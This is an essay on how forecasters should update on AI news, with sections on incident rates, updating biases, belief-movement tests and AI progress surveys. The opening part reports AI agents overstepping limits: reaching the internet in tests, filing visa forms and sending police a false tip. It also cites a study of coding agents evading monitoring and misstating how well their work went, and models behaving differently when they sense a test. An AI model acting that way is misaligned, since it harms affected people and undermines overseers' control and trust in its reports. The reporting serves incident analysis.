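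On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described another batch of cases, including models that submitted forms on real websites or got around limits on their access. The company said that the real-world impact was minimal and rated these cases as significantly less severe than the earlier ones. In one case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

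Calculating a rate from the four serious Anthropic cases requires choosing a denominator, and the company's September assessment includes several possible ones.

| Transcripts searched | Incidents found | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 from cybersecurity tests in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million that an automatic first scan flagged for signs of internet access | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
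| 481 million of many kinds | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, and neither is a good predictor. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where the models were told they had no internet access but a faulty setup had left it open. A better estimate multiplies how often a model gets such an opportunity by how often it takes it. In Anthropic's simulation of the worst case, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The incidents were rare mainly because the opportunities were rare. This is the kind of mechanism Alexander's critics had in mind, and it could not be found by counting incidents. Anthropic is cautious, however, about how far the simulation's results apply to real situations.

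The shared cause also means the incidents are not independent. Suppose a forecaster starts with a mean of 0.1 serious intrusions a year and gives that prior the weight of ten years of data. If she counts the OpenAI case and Anthropic's four as five separate events in one year, her estimate rises to 0.55. If she counts Anthropic's four as one event, making two in total, it rises to 0.27.

It's also unclear how far behavior in tests predicts behavior in ordinary use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), OpenAI researchers compared the two for six models. All six handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misjudged what the test was for. If this holds more widely, incidents in tests overstate how often such behavior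 occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic likewise thinks the behavior in its four cases is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. But both companies would prefer this to be true, and Hsu and Arnesen studied different situations from those that led to the intrusions.

Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults can be, but did not involve a new kind of fault. None of the models pursued goals beyond its assigned task or tried to escape oversight. No enormous loss occurred, so the calculation for heavy tails doesn't apply directly. The evidence about severity is what the models did and what they managed to reach, and a forecaster has to judge how much worse the outcome could have been.

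Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have taken their statements at face value. Forecasters who had updated on the July explanation had to update again six weeks later.

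### Why the number of reports rose

The number of reports is a product of three things:

reports = agent sessions × share of sessions with misbehavior × share of those cases that someone finds and reports

Only the middle factor measures how the models behave. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that collects users' posts on X, logged almost twice as many cases in July as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the counts as 158 in June and 306 in July. If the use of agents grew by 10% in July and users became 50% more willing to post, misbehavior per session rose by 17%. If users were no more willing to post than before, it rose by 76%. These growth figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown. The Observatory warns that its counts depend on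 both agent use and users' willingness to post, according to InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026).

Daily counts would help show whether publicity caused July's rise in reports. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July could have prompted people to post about their own agents. A jump on that date would suggest publicity, while a steady climb from the start of the month would suggest more use or worse behavior. If June's pace had continued through 20 July, the remaining eleven days would have needed about 18 reports a day to reach July's total, three and a half times the June rate. The Observatory also found that the share of serious cases rose. This is mild evidence that publicity isn't the whole explanation, because making people readier to post should mostly add trivial cases.

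More searching explains much of the rise in the companies' own disclosures. In late September, the news site Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Days earlier, OpenAI had spoken of dozens (Marcus 2026, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). A roughly thousandfold increase within a week is too fast to reflect an equal worsening in the models' behavior. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

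The dates fit this explanation too. Anthropic's fourth intrusion took place in January, but the company found it only after noticing in August that its first search had missed a set of transcripts. One of its models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July, and Anthropic noticed in late September. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) identifies that model as Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the incident did not involve the newest generation. A forecaster looking for a trend should plot incidents by the day they happened and remember that counts for the latest months will be too low, because some incidents have not been found yet.

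Many incidents remain unreported. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. But in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined a sample of 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe attempts to evade monitoring in about 2% and severe misstatements of how well the work had gone in about 2%. That is roughly 170 sessions for each behavior, more than the Observatory's total for June. A small increase in searching can therefore double the public count even if agents' behavior stays the same.

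There is less evidence that the models themselves have become worse. Anthropic found that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models, though Mythos 5 was a bad exception. But that finding covers only one company and one fault. An agent that misbehaves less often can still do more damage if it is more capable and people give it more access.

The dull October cases may be more useful than the dramatic July ones for estimating how often such failures happen. Hoefer notes that investigators learn from an accident what failed once, while near-misses can show them what nearly fails repeatedly. US agencies have begun to ask developers for information on both. Repeating a study like Zhang's would be better still, because it has a known number of sessions and doesn't depend on whether anyone complains. A rise from 2% to 2.5% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance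 in another 8,600 comparable sessions studied with the same method, and a doubling would be easy to detect.

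## How people misjudge news, and how to check one's own updates

People make most of their updates by feel, without any arithmetic. Researchers long disagreed about whether this leads them to overreact or underreact, because laboratory subjects usually updated too little while investors seemed to update too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, traced much of the disagreement to the strength of the evidence. On average, people make too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones.

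### One card from one of two decks

The three economists told 500 people that a computer had picked either a green or a purple deck of cards, with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades. Each participant saw the suit of one card from the chosen deck and stated the probability that the deck was purple. More accurate answers gave participants a better chance of a bonus. If 60% of the purple deck and 40% of the green deck are diamonds, a participant who sees a diamond should raise her probability of purple from 50% to 60%. The economists varied the correct answer from just over 50% to about 95% by changing the mix of suits.

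Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and when the card carried no information, 96% stayed at exactly 50%. But participants treated very weak signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and very strong signals as about two-thirds as strong. Strength here means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and a simple rule fits the averages:

perceived strength = k × (true strength)^β

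A perfect Bayesian would have k and β equal to 1. Augenblick and colleagues estimated k at 0.88 and β at 0.76. Because β is below 1, perceived strength grows more slowly than true strength. A card that should move someone from 50% to 90% has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a strength of 2.20. Under the rule, its perceived strength is 0.88 × 2.20^0.76 = 1.60, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5, so the person would answer 83%.

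| Correct answer, from 50% | Likelihood ratio | Answer under the fitted rule | Ratio it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 52% | 1.08 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 56% | 1.3 |
| 64% | 1.8 | 64% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 4 | 76% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 9 | 83% | 5.0 |
| 95% | 19 | 88% | 7.4 |

People overreact to signals weaker than about 64% and underreact to stronger ones. Earlier experiments that showed people a single signal of this kind never used one weaker than 60%, which helps explain why they found mostly underreaction.

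According to the economists, this happens because people can tell which way news should move their estimate but not how far, so they shade the size of their update toward a typical one. The data fit this explanation fairly well. The pattern was stronger among people who gave erratic answers or did worse on a short reasoning test, and in earlier rounds, when participants had less practice.

The pattern seems robust, but the numbers, including the crossover point, vary too much between settings to use the rule in reverse and correct a felt ratio from 5 to 9. In a second card experiment, each participant's prior was 50% in some rounds and 33% or 25% in others, and Augenblick and colleagues put β at 0.61 and the crossover at 68%. They also asked 500 basketball fans for a team's chance of winning before and after a shot, and compared the answers with a calculator based on past games. The fans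 gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of it. The estimates for the fans (k = 0.40, β = 0.41) imply a crossover at only about 55%.

A forecaster who follows AI news sees far more weak signals than strong ones, and her errors in reading them add up. Suppose she starts at 20% and reads ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04 in favor of her hypothesis. Their combined ratio is about 1.5, which should take her to 27%. If she updates after each report and misreads it as the card players did, she will reach 35%. If she waits and updates once on all ten, misreading their combined strength in the same way, she will reach 28%.

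### Complexity, surprise and the kind of question

The card players had only two decks to consider, but forecasts about AI usually allow more possibilities. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) found in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* that adding possibilities can turn underreaction into overreaction. In their experiments, people generally underreacted when there were two equally likely possibilities. With three, most people overreacted, and the overreaction kept growing as the number rose to 11, the most they tested.

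Ba and colleagues give the example of an asset that may be good or bad. A good one has a 70% chance of rising in price and a bad one has a 30% chance, so an investor who thinks the two are equally likely should raise the probability of "good" from 50% to 70% after a rise. If there are also three middling types, with chances of 60%, 50% and 40%, and all five types are equally likely, a rise should increase the probability of the best type only from 20% to 28%. Ba and colleagues argue that people can't attend to all five types at once, so they concentrate on the one that the news most resembles and give it too much weight. Similarly, a startling model release resembles the fastest scenario for AI progress, and a forecaster may forget how well it also fits the second and third fastest.

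They also found that, even with only two possibilities, people overreacted to signals that contradicted what they had thought likely and underreacted to signals that confirmed it. This complicates the lesson from the cards, because a surprising AI development may be both strong evidence, which people tend to underrate, and unexpected evidence on a complex question, which they tend to overrate. The experiments don't show which tendency will be stronger in a given case.

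How people update also depends on what they are asked to estimate. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) gave participants the same signals for two tasks. Participants underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when forecasting future outcomes. After reading a single report, a forecaster could therefore update too little on whether AI progress has sped up and too much on next year's benchmark score. If she records both estimates, she can at least check whether they are consistent.

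*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026) proposes a theory that covers several of these patterns. In this theory, the strength of a signal depends on several features of the situation, and people start from a guess based on experience and adjust it only for the features they notice. People who neglect one feature overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, while people who neglect several can overreact to both. So before deciding how much to update on a report, a forecaster should list what its strength depends on, such as the number of attempts and the reliability of the source.

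### Adding up separate pieces of evidence

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky (1992) found that people attend mainly to the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it looks, and less to its weight, such as the size of the sample. Suppose a model solves either 60% or 40% of a certain kind of problem, and the two rates are equally likely at first. Three successes in three attempts have a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, which raises the probability of the higher rate to 77%. Ten successes in 17 attempts have the same ratio, because each of the seven failures cancels a success and leaves three, even though three out of three looks far more convincing.

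In the card experiments, Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards than to a single card carrying the same total information, however strong that information was. This limits the benefit of saving up weak reports to judge together. Doing so keeps a forecaster from overreacting to each one, but the forecaster may then give the whole batch too little weight.

People can make much larger errors when the event is rare. *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2024) describes a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have and two independent screening tests for it. The trait is present in 70% of babies who test positive on test A and 20% of those who test positive on test B. What is the probability that a baby who tests positive on both has the trait?

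The answer is 98.3%. The prior odds are 1 to 99. Test A alone raises them to 7 to 3, so its likelihood ratio is 231. Test B alone raises them to 1 to 4, so its ratio is 24.75. Multiplying gives

1/99 × 231 × 24.75 = 57.75

or odds of almost 58 to 1. When Piccione and Rubinstein surveyed people, common answers were 14% (the product of the two figures), 20% (the lower one), 45% (their average), 70% (the higher one) and 76% (the chance that at least one of two independent events with those probabilities happens). Only the last of these rules even recognizes that two positive tests are better evidence than one.

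It takes strong evidence to raise a probability from 1% to 20%, but the tests seem weak because 20% is still a low number. People can make the same mistake with forecasts of AI disasters, which often start near 1%. Suppose two analysts share a prior of 1%, study independent evidence, and each arrive at 20%. A manager who averages their forecasts will get 20%, but their combined evidence justifies 86%. If both analysts had read the same report, 20% would be right. So before combining forecasts, the manager needs to ask each analyst what her prior was and what evidence she used.

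### Individuals who overreact and averages that underreact

Averaging also explains why professional economists can underreact to news as a group while overreacting individually. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) compared changes in the average forecast with the errors that followed. When the average inflation forecast went up, inflation tended to exceed even the new forecast, so the average had moved too little. Pedro Bordalo and colleagues (2020) made the same comparison for individual forecasters and found that, for most economic series, someone who raised her forecast had usually raised it too far. There are exceptions, and Ba and colleagues mention underreaction in forecasts of short-term interest rates and inflation.

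Both findings can be true of the same group. Suppose a new model will score 10 points higher on a benchmark than everyone forecast. Each forecaster gets a different hint about the size of this surprise, and the hints are so noisy that each forecaster should raise her forecast by only a quarter of what her hint suggests. Across a large group the noise cancels out, so the average hint is 10 points and the average forecast rises by 2.5. Now suppose they all overreact and raise their forecasts by 40% of what their hints suggest. Someone with a hint of 20 points raises her forecast by 8 instead of 5, but the average forecast still rises by only 4, which leaves it 6 points too low.

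Someone combining forecasts can therefore often improve the average by moving it further from the starting point. That is not a reason for individual forecasters to exaggerate their own updates. The correction also depends on the forecasters knowing different things. If they have all seen the same hint of 20 points, the average overreacts as much as they do. Big AI announcements are closer to this case, since everyone reads them on the same day. That may be why the median FrontierMath forecast in the AI Digest survey overshot after OpenAI announced o3.

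### Expected movement equals expected learning

Laboratory experimenters know the correct answer, but we can test whether someone changes her mind too much even on a real forecast, where nobody knows it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that compares belief movement with the fall in uncertainty. Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and falls to zero when the answer is known. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

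The proof takes one line of algebra. If a belief goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian's expected future belief equals her present belief, so p − q averages zero, and so does the whole expression. The right-hand side also shows that movement is too high on average if the forecaster's beliefs tend to fall when they are above 50% and rise when they are below it.

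Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the equality with the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. This probability starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

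Now take a forecaster whose probability for some AI event goes 30%, 60%, 35%, 55%, 40% over a few months. Her movement is

0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² = 0.215

Her uncertainty rose by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24. She has changed her mind substantially four times and knows slightly less than when she began.

One stream of forecasts proves little, even when it looks as bad as this one, because the equality holds only on average and real news sometimes points one way and then the other. Suppose the event then happens, which brings her total movement to 0.575. From a 30% start the expected total is 0.21, and movement can't be negative, so a perfect Bayesian would have a total this large at most 37% of the time (0.21/0.575). By the same argument, we could reject Bayesian updating at the usual 5% level for someone who starts at 50% only if her movement exceeded 5. Augenblick and Rabin prove that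 a threshold of about 2 is enough, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold may be about 1.3. Even that is more than five times the expected amount. Too little movement in a single stream can't show that a forecaster is irrational, because she may have had no news.

The test becomes useful when it covers many questions. Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use it only on datasets with a total movement of at least 3, which takes about 15 questions that start at 30%. They applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than there should have been. People who moved more than other forecasters on one question tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a stable personal trait.

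The test is useful for long-range AI forecasts because it works on questions that are still open, by comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty so far. But it needs probabilities. If someone's expected date for human-level AI goes from 2035 to 2029 and back to 2033, the test can't show that she overreacted, since such swings would be normal if she thinks the date could fall anywhere in a century. If she also states the probability of human-level AI by 2030, the test can check her changes in that number.

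### Betting odds and stock options

A group can pass the test on average and still make both errors. Augenblick and Rabin found that movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty in odds from the betting exchange Betfair. Augenblick and colleagues then split about 260,000 sporting events on the same exchange into early and late stages. Early in a match, when a goal or a basket reveals little about the final result, the odds moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Late in a match, when a goal or a basket reveals a lot, they mostly moved less than it justified. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it had come for the fans in the experiment.

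Options on the S&P 500 share index showed the same pattern from 1996 to 2018. These contracts pay out according to the index's level on a fixed date, so their prices imply probabilities for that level. Months before that date, the probabilities moved up and down from day to day, but uncertainty barely fell. In roughly the last ten trading days, the probabilities moved too little.

These results are less conclusive than the card experiments. Prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, though adjusting for this barely changed the result for options. The economists also couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time remaining as a substitute. Still, traders with real money at stake made the same errors as volunteers guessing the color of a deck.

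A forecaster can use the time left on an AI question to judge whether she is more likely to be overreacting or underreacting to news. A single week's news is usually weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2035, so she should suspect overreaction if her forecast for 2035 changes every week. On a question that closes in two weeks, she should worry more about updating too little.

### Small steps and accurate forecasters

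People often advise forecasters to make many small updates. *Small steps to accuracy*, by Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, provides the best evidence for this advice. It studied 515 forecasters on 481 questions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran for four seasons between 2011 and 2015. Each forecaster worked without seeing other people's forecasts and could update at any time.

Researchers measured how often forecasters updated, how large the changes were, and how often forecasters re-entered their previous forecast. For example, a forecaster who enters 25%, 25%, 45% and 9% has re-entered a forecast once and made two changes, which average 28 points. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The least skilled tended to re-enter their first judgment or make rare, large changes.

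Shrinking everyone's updates made forecasts less accurate when Atanasov and colleagues tested it. They replayed each person's forecasts with every update made larger or smaller, and 65% of the forecasters would have been more accurate with larger ones. People who made small updates did better because their initial forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. Someone who starts with a poor forecast and copies their small updates will stay wrong for longer. The frequent updaters are worth copying, because they looked up more information and improved as the question went on.

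Most forecasters can need larger updates even though forecasters in the same series of tournaments moved 20% too much, because the two analyses covered different groups of people and weighted them differently. The 20% figure comes from squaring the changes, which gives a lot of influence to a few people who make huge ones, while the 65% figure counts every forecaster equally. Both can also be true of one person who overreacts to weak news and underreacts to strong news.

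Suppose she starts at 50%. In the first half of the forecasting period, she moves to 60% after each of six empty reports, returning to 50% each time. Then strong evidence arrives that warrants 90%, but she moves only to 75%. Her expected movement, including the final jump when the question resolves, is 0.295, which is 18% more than the 0.25 a Bayesian would expect. The table shows how making all her changes 30% larger or smaller affects her accuracy. The penalty is the average squared distance from the warranted belief, assuming that she spends half of the early period away from 50%.

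| Size of all updates | Early detours | Belief after the strong evidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% smaller | to 57% | 67.5% | 0.027 |
| Her own | to 60% | 75% | 0.014 |
| 30% larger | to 63% | 82.5% | 0.007 |

Larger updates help her despite her excess movement, because she gains more on the one report that mattered than she loses on the other six. She would do better still to ignore those six and move all the way to 90% on the seventh, but scaling every update by the same factor can't achieve that.

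Atanasov and colleagues also caution that small updates may work less well in fields where conditions shift suddenly, and AI may be such a field. A forecaster who never moved more than five points at a time would have done well in most weeks of 2026, but would have updated too little in the few most important ones.

### Keeping a log of updates

A forecaster can't see any of these errors in a single update, so she needs a record. For each update, she can write down the date, the old probability, the news and its source, how probable that news was under each hypothesis, and the new probability. If she writes down those likelihoods before the new probability, she can't choose them afterward to justify a number she already liked.

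Where she did not write down a ratio, she can work it out from the change in her odds. For the forecaster who went 30%, 60%, 35%, 55%, 40%, the log would look like this:

| Change | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 30% to 60% | 3.5 in favor |
| 60% to 35% | 2.8 against |
| 35% to 55% | 2.3 in favor |
| 55% to 40% | 1.8 against |

She treated four reports as fairly strong evidence, but together they changed her odds by a factor of only 1.6. She should look up why she reversed each time. If the second report showed that the first was wrong, she was right to lower her odds again. If she had just calmed down, the first ratio should have been closer to 1, and she now knows that she can overreact to that kind of story.

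She can sort each day's news by the ratio she has written down. If the ratio is below about 2, she is in the range where the card players overreacted, and can review such items together once a week. If it is above about 4, she should update the same day and ask what is keeping her from making the full update. At the weekly review she needs to look for news, because the weaker forecasters merely re-entered their old numbers. If she finds none, she can leave her number unchanged.

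Every few months, she can add up the movement across all her questions and compare it with the total fall in uncertainty. She has to include questions whose forecasts barely moved, because picking only those that moved a lot would guarantee an excess of movement. Once total movement has passed 3, an excess of 20% or more deserves attention, though it could still be chance in such a small sample. She should also make the comparison separately for questions that were far from closing and questions that were near it, because the two errors can cancel out.

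When enough questions have resolved, she can recalculate her Brier scores with every update 30% larger and then 30% smaller, as the tournament researchers did. If larger updates would have helped mainly after strong news, she shares the common pattern of underreacting to it. If they would have helped everywhere, her initial forecasts may be the problem, and she should spend more time on base rates before entering her first forecast. The movement test would probably miss this problem, because in simulations it rarely detected a forecaster who updated correctly from a wrong starting point.

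A forecaster can update badly and still be well calibrated, meaning that events to which she gives 80% happen 80% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who forgets all earlier evidence and bases each forecast only on the latest signal can be perfectly calibrated. Her beliefs would keep jumping around without getting closer to the truth.

### How AI forecasting systems revise

AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as skilled people on standard questions. But measuring accuracy takes only one forecast per question, so a system can score well without anyone having checked how it revises its forecasts.

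Automation alone doesn't guarantee good revisions. Augenblick and Rabin tested a conventional algorithm from the website Fangraphs that continually estimated the home team's chance of winning during baseball games from 2006 to 2010. The uncertainty in its estimates fell slightly more than their movement justified, which is the opposite of the error they found in human forecasters.

Language models may share this tendency. *Martingale Score* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined how models' beliefs changed as they reasoned about questions, including some about future events. A Bayesian's current belief should not predict the direction of its next change, but the models' beliefs often did, and the models tended to become more confident in whatever they already favored. The study used models from 2025 or earlier and looked at changes during reasoning rather than after news, so it is only indirect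 evidence about how current systems respond to a surprise.

Random variation can push a system in the other direction. Suppose it produces a fresh forecast every day, and its answers vary with a standard deviation of 3 points even when nothing has happened. Each day's change then adds 2 × 0.03² = 0.0018 to its movement on average. This adds up to 0.18 over 100 days, almost as much as the 0.21 that a question starting at 30% should produce before it resolves. A user who reads meaning into the daily changes would be reacting mostly to noise. If the operator averages nine independent runs a day, the extra movement drops to 0.02.

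Operators can also run checks that are impossible with people, who can't unread a report. They can rerun the system with the same reports in a different order, which should not change its final probability. To test how it handles a retraction, they can compare its forecast after a false report is retracted with its forecast from a fresh run without that report.

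## How AI forecasts have moved after past surprises

Few forecasters publish a log of their updates, so most evidence on how beliefs about AI have changed comes from survey questions asked more than once. A handful of people also revise their forecasts in public and explain why.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers.

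In its first survey, LEAP asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. LEAP repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times.

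| Group | Mean level, mid-2025 | Mean level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These changes are small given that METR's estimate of the best model's time horizon rose from under 4 hours to about 12 over the same nine months. But they aren't necessarily an underreaction, because AI's impact in 2040 depends on much more than this year's models, and people who had expected rapid progress had little to revise.

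Individual answers also moved more than the averages show. Of the 264 people, 74% stayed within one level of their old answer, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one. It's odd that so many made large moves in opposite directions after the same public news. Some may have had good reasons, but others had probably forgotten their old answer and made up a new one.

The panel did worse on a question about the near future. When the 2026 survey opened, the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, about eight months later. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and while it was still running, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

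That forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every 216 days, slightly slower than METR's average since 2019. If the experts had used METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, they would have predicted 5.8 hours. (METR calculated both of its rates at 50% success, and the horizon at 80% may grow at a different rate.) So the panel seems to have expected growth to slow from its recent pace, although METR had published the 131-day figure in January.

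The experts' longer forecast was even slower, with the 80% horizon reaching eight hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes one and a quarter doublings, so this implies a doubling about every three years from 2027, roughly five times slower than the average since 2019. These are medians of answers to separate questions, so perhaps nobody on the panel held exactly this view, but it is hard to read the trend in a way that supports it.

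LEAP defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is about 2057. Anyone comparing 2050 with a date from a survey that didn't ask respondents to assume AGI would arrive would mistake a difference in the questions for a change in opinion.

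FRI made a similar mistake. It first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of a "rapid progress" scenario by 2030, but it had asked them what share of panelists would choose that scenario as the best match for reality in 2030. The two can differ, just as a forecaster can expect a candidate to win 23% of the vote and still give her almost no chance of being elected. FRI changed the wording after readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out the error.

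LEAP's next two surveys didn't repeat the question about 2040, so its before-and-after comparison ends before the mathematical results of the autumn. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the first survey, which closed on 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and 25% by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but forecasters should still have raised their estimates because the directive showed that the government was willing to act. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the second survey, which closed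 on 7 July and asked about AI's benefits.

### Surveys of AI researchers since 2016

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times with nearly the same questions. In one, respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that it then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

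Different people answered each survey, so the results don't necessarily show six years of underreaction followed by a sudden correction. The 2022 survey had 740 respondents from two conferences, while AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 from six publication venues. The wording of the question also affects the median far more than the survey year does. When AI Impacts asked a similar-sounding question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The medians for the two versions of the question differ by 69 years in the 2023 survey, about five times the 13-year shift that made the news. Adamczewski (2024) also points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates depend on judgment calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.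 The medians for both versions moved earlier, so the direction of the shift is probably real, but the 13-year figure is less reliable.

The surveys also ask about specific milestones, which are easier to check. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded 32 of them in 2023. The 2016 panel did well, with six milestones arriving earlier than its median date and six later. Nine milestones had arrived earlier than the 2022 panel predicted, and none later.

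The fact that nine milestones arrived early and none late is weaker evidence against the 2022 panel than it seems. The panel's earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so none could have been late by 2023. Only the number of early arrivals is informative. Eight of the nine came so early that the panel had given each less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. With 32 milestones, a well-calibrated panel should expect about three such surprises in total, and this one had eight within a year. Some of the eight had already happened when the panel made its forecasts. For example, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the panel predicted that this would happen in 2027.

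Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for a hard problem instead of forecasting. Someone who always says "six years" will predict 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change and the six-year shift this habit would produce.

The slide in forecast dates doesn't prove his point on its own. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance of arriving each year, and an even chance of arriving within six years. If six years pass without it, it still has an even chance of arriving within the next six, so a rational forecaster should name a date six years later than before. This reasoning can't justify the 2022 panel's dates for things that AI had already done. It also doesn't fit a field in which progress builds up, because years of visible progress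 should bring a milestone nearer even when nobody has reached it yet.

### Forecasts of AI in mathematics

Mathematics was one of the few areas in which researchers sharply raised their expectations of AI. In 2016 they expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals by 2066, and in 2022 they expected this by 2037. They also moved their forecast for when AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, from 2051 to 2027. Even so, they greatly underestimated AI's progress.

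AI Impacts' December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, used a lower threshold. It asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave 60% by 2040.

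In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft statement by two Dutch academics, predicts that people will remember 2026 as the year mathematics changed.

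Both outcomes were surprising, but the forecasts hadn't ruled them out. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, the researchers' median of 2054 gives about a 4% probability of one by September 2026. The same assumption turns LEAP's 60% by 2040 into a 6% chance within a year of the survey.

LEAP's experts had also disagreed widely about the chance of a solution by 2040. A quarter had put it at 81% or more, and a quarter at 30% or less. If those chances are spread evenly over the years, they imply about a 10% and a 2% chance of a solution in the first year. The event was therefore between four and five times as probable on the optimists' view as on the pessimists'. Someone who had thought the two views equally credible should now put the probability that the optimists are right at a little over 80%. That is a substantial update about whom to believe on mathematics, but applying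 the same ratio to their views on, say, unemployment would be hard to justify.

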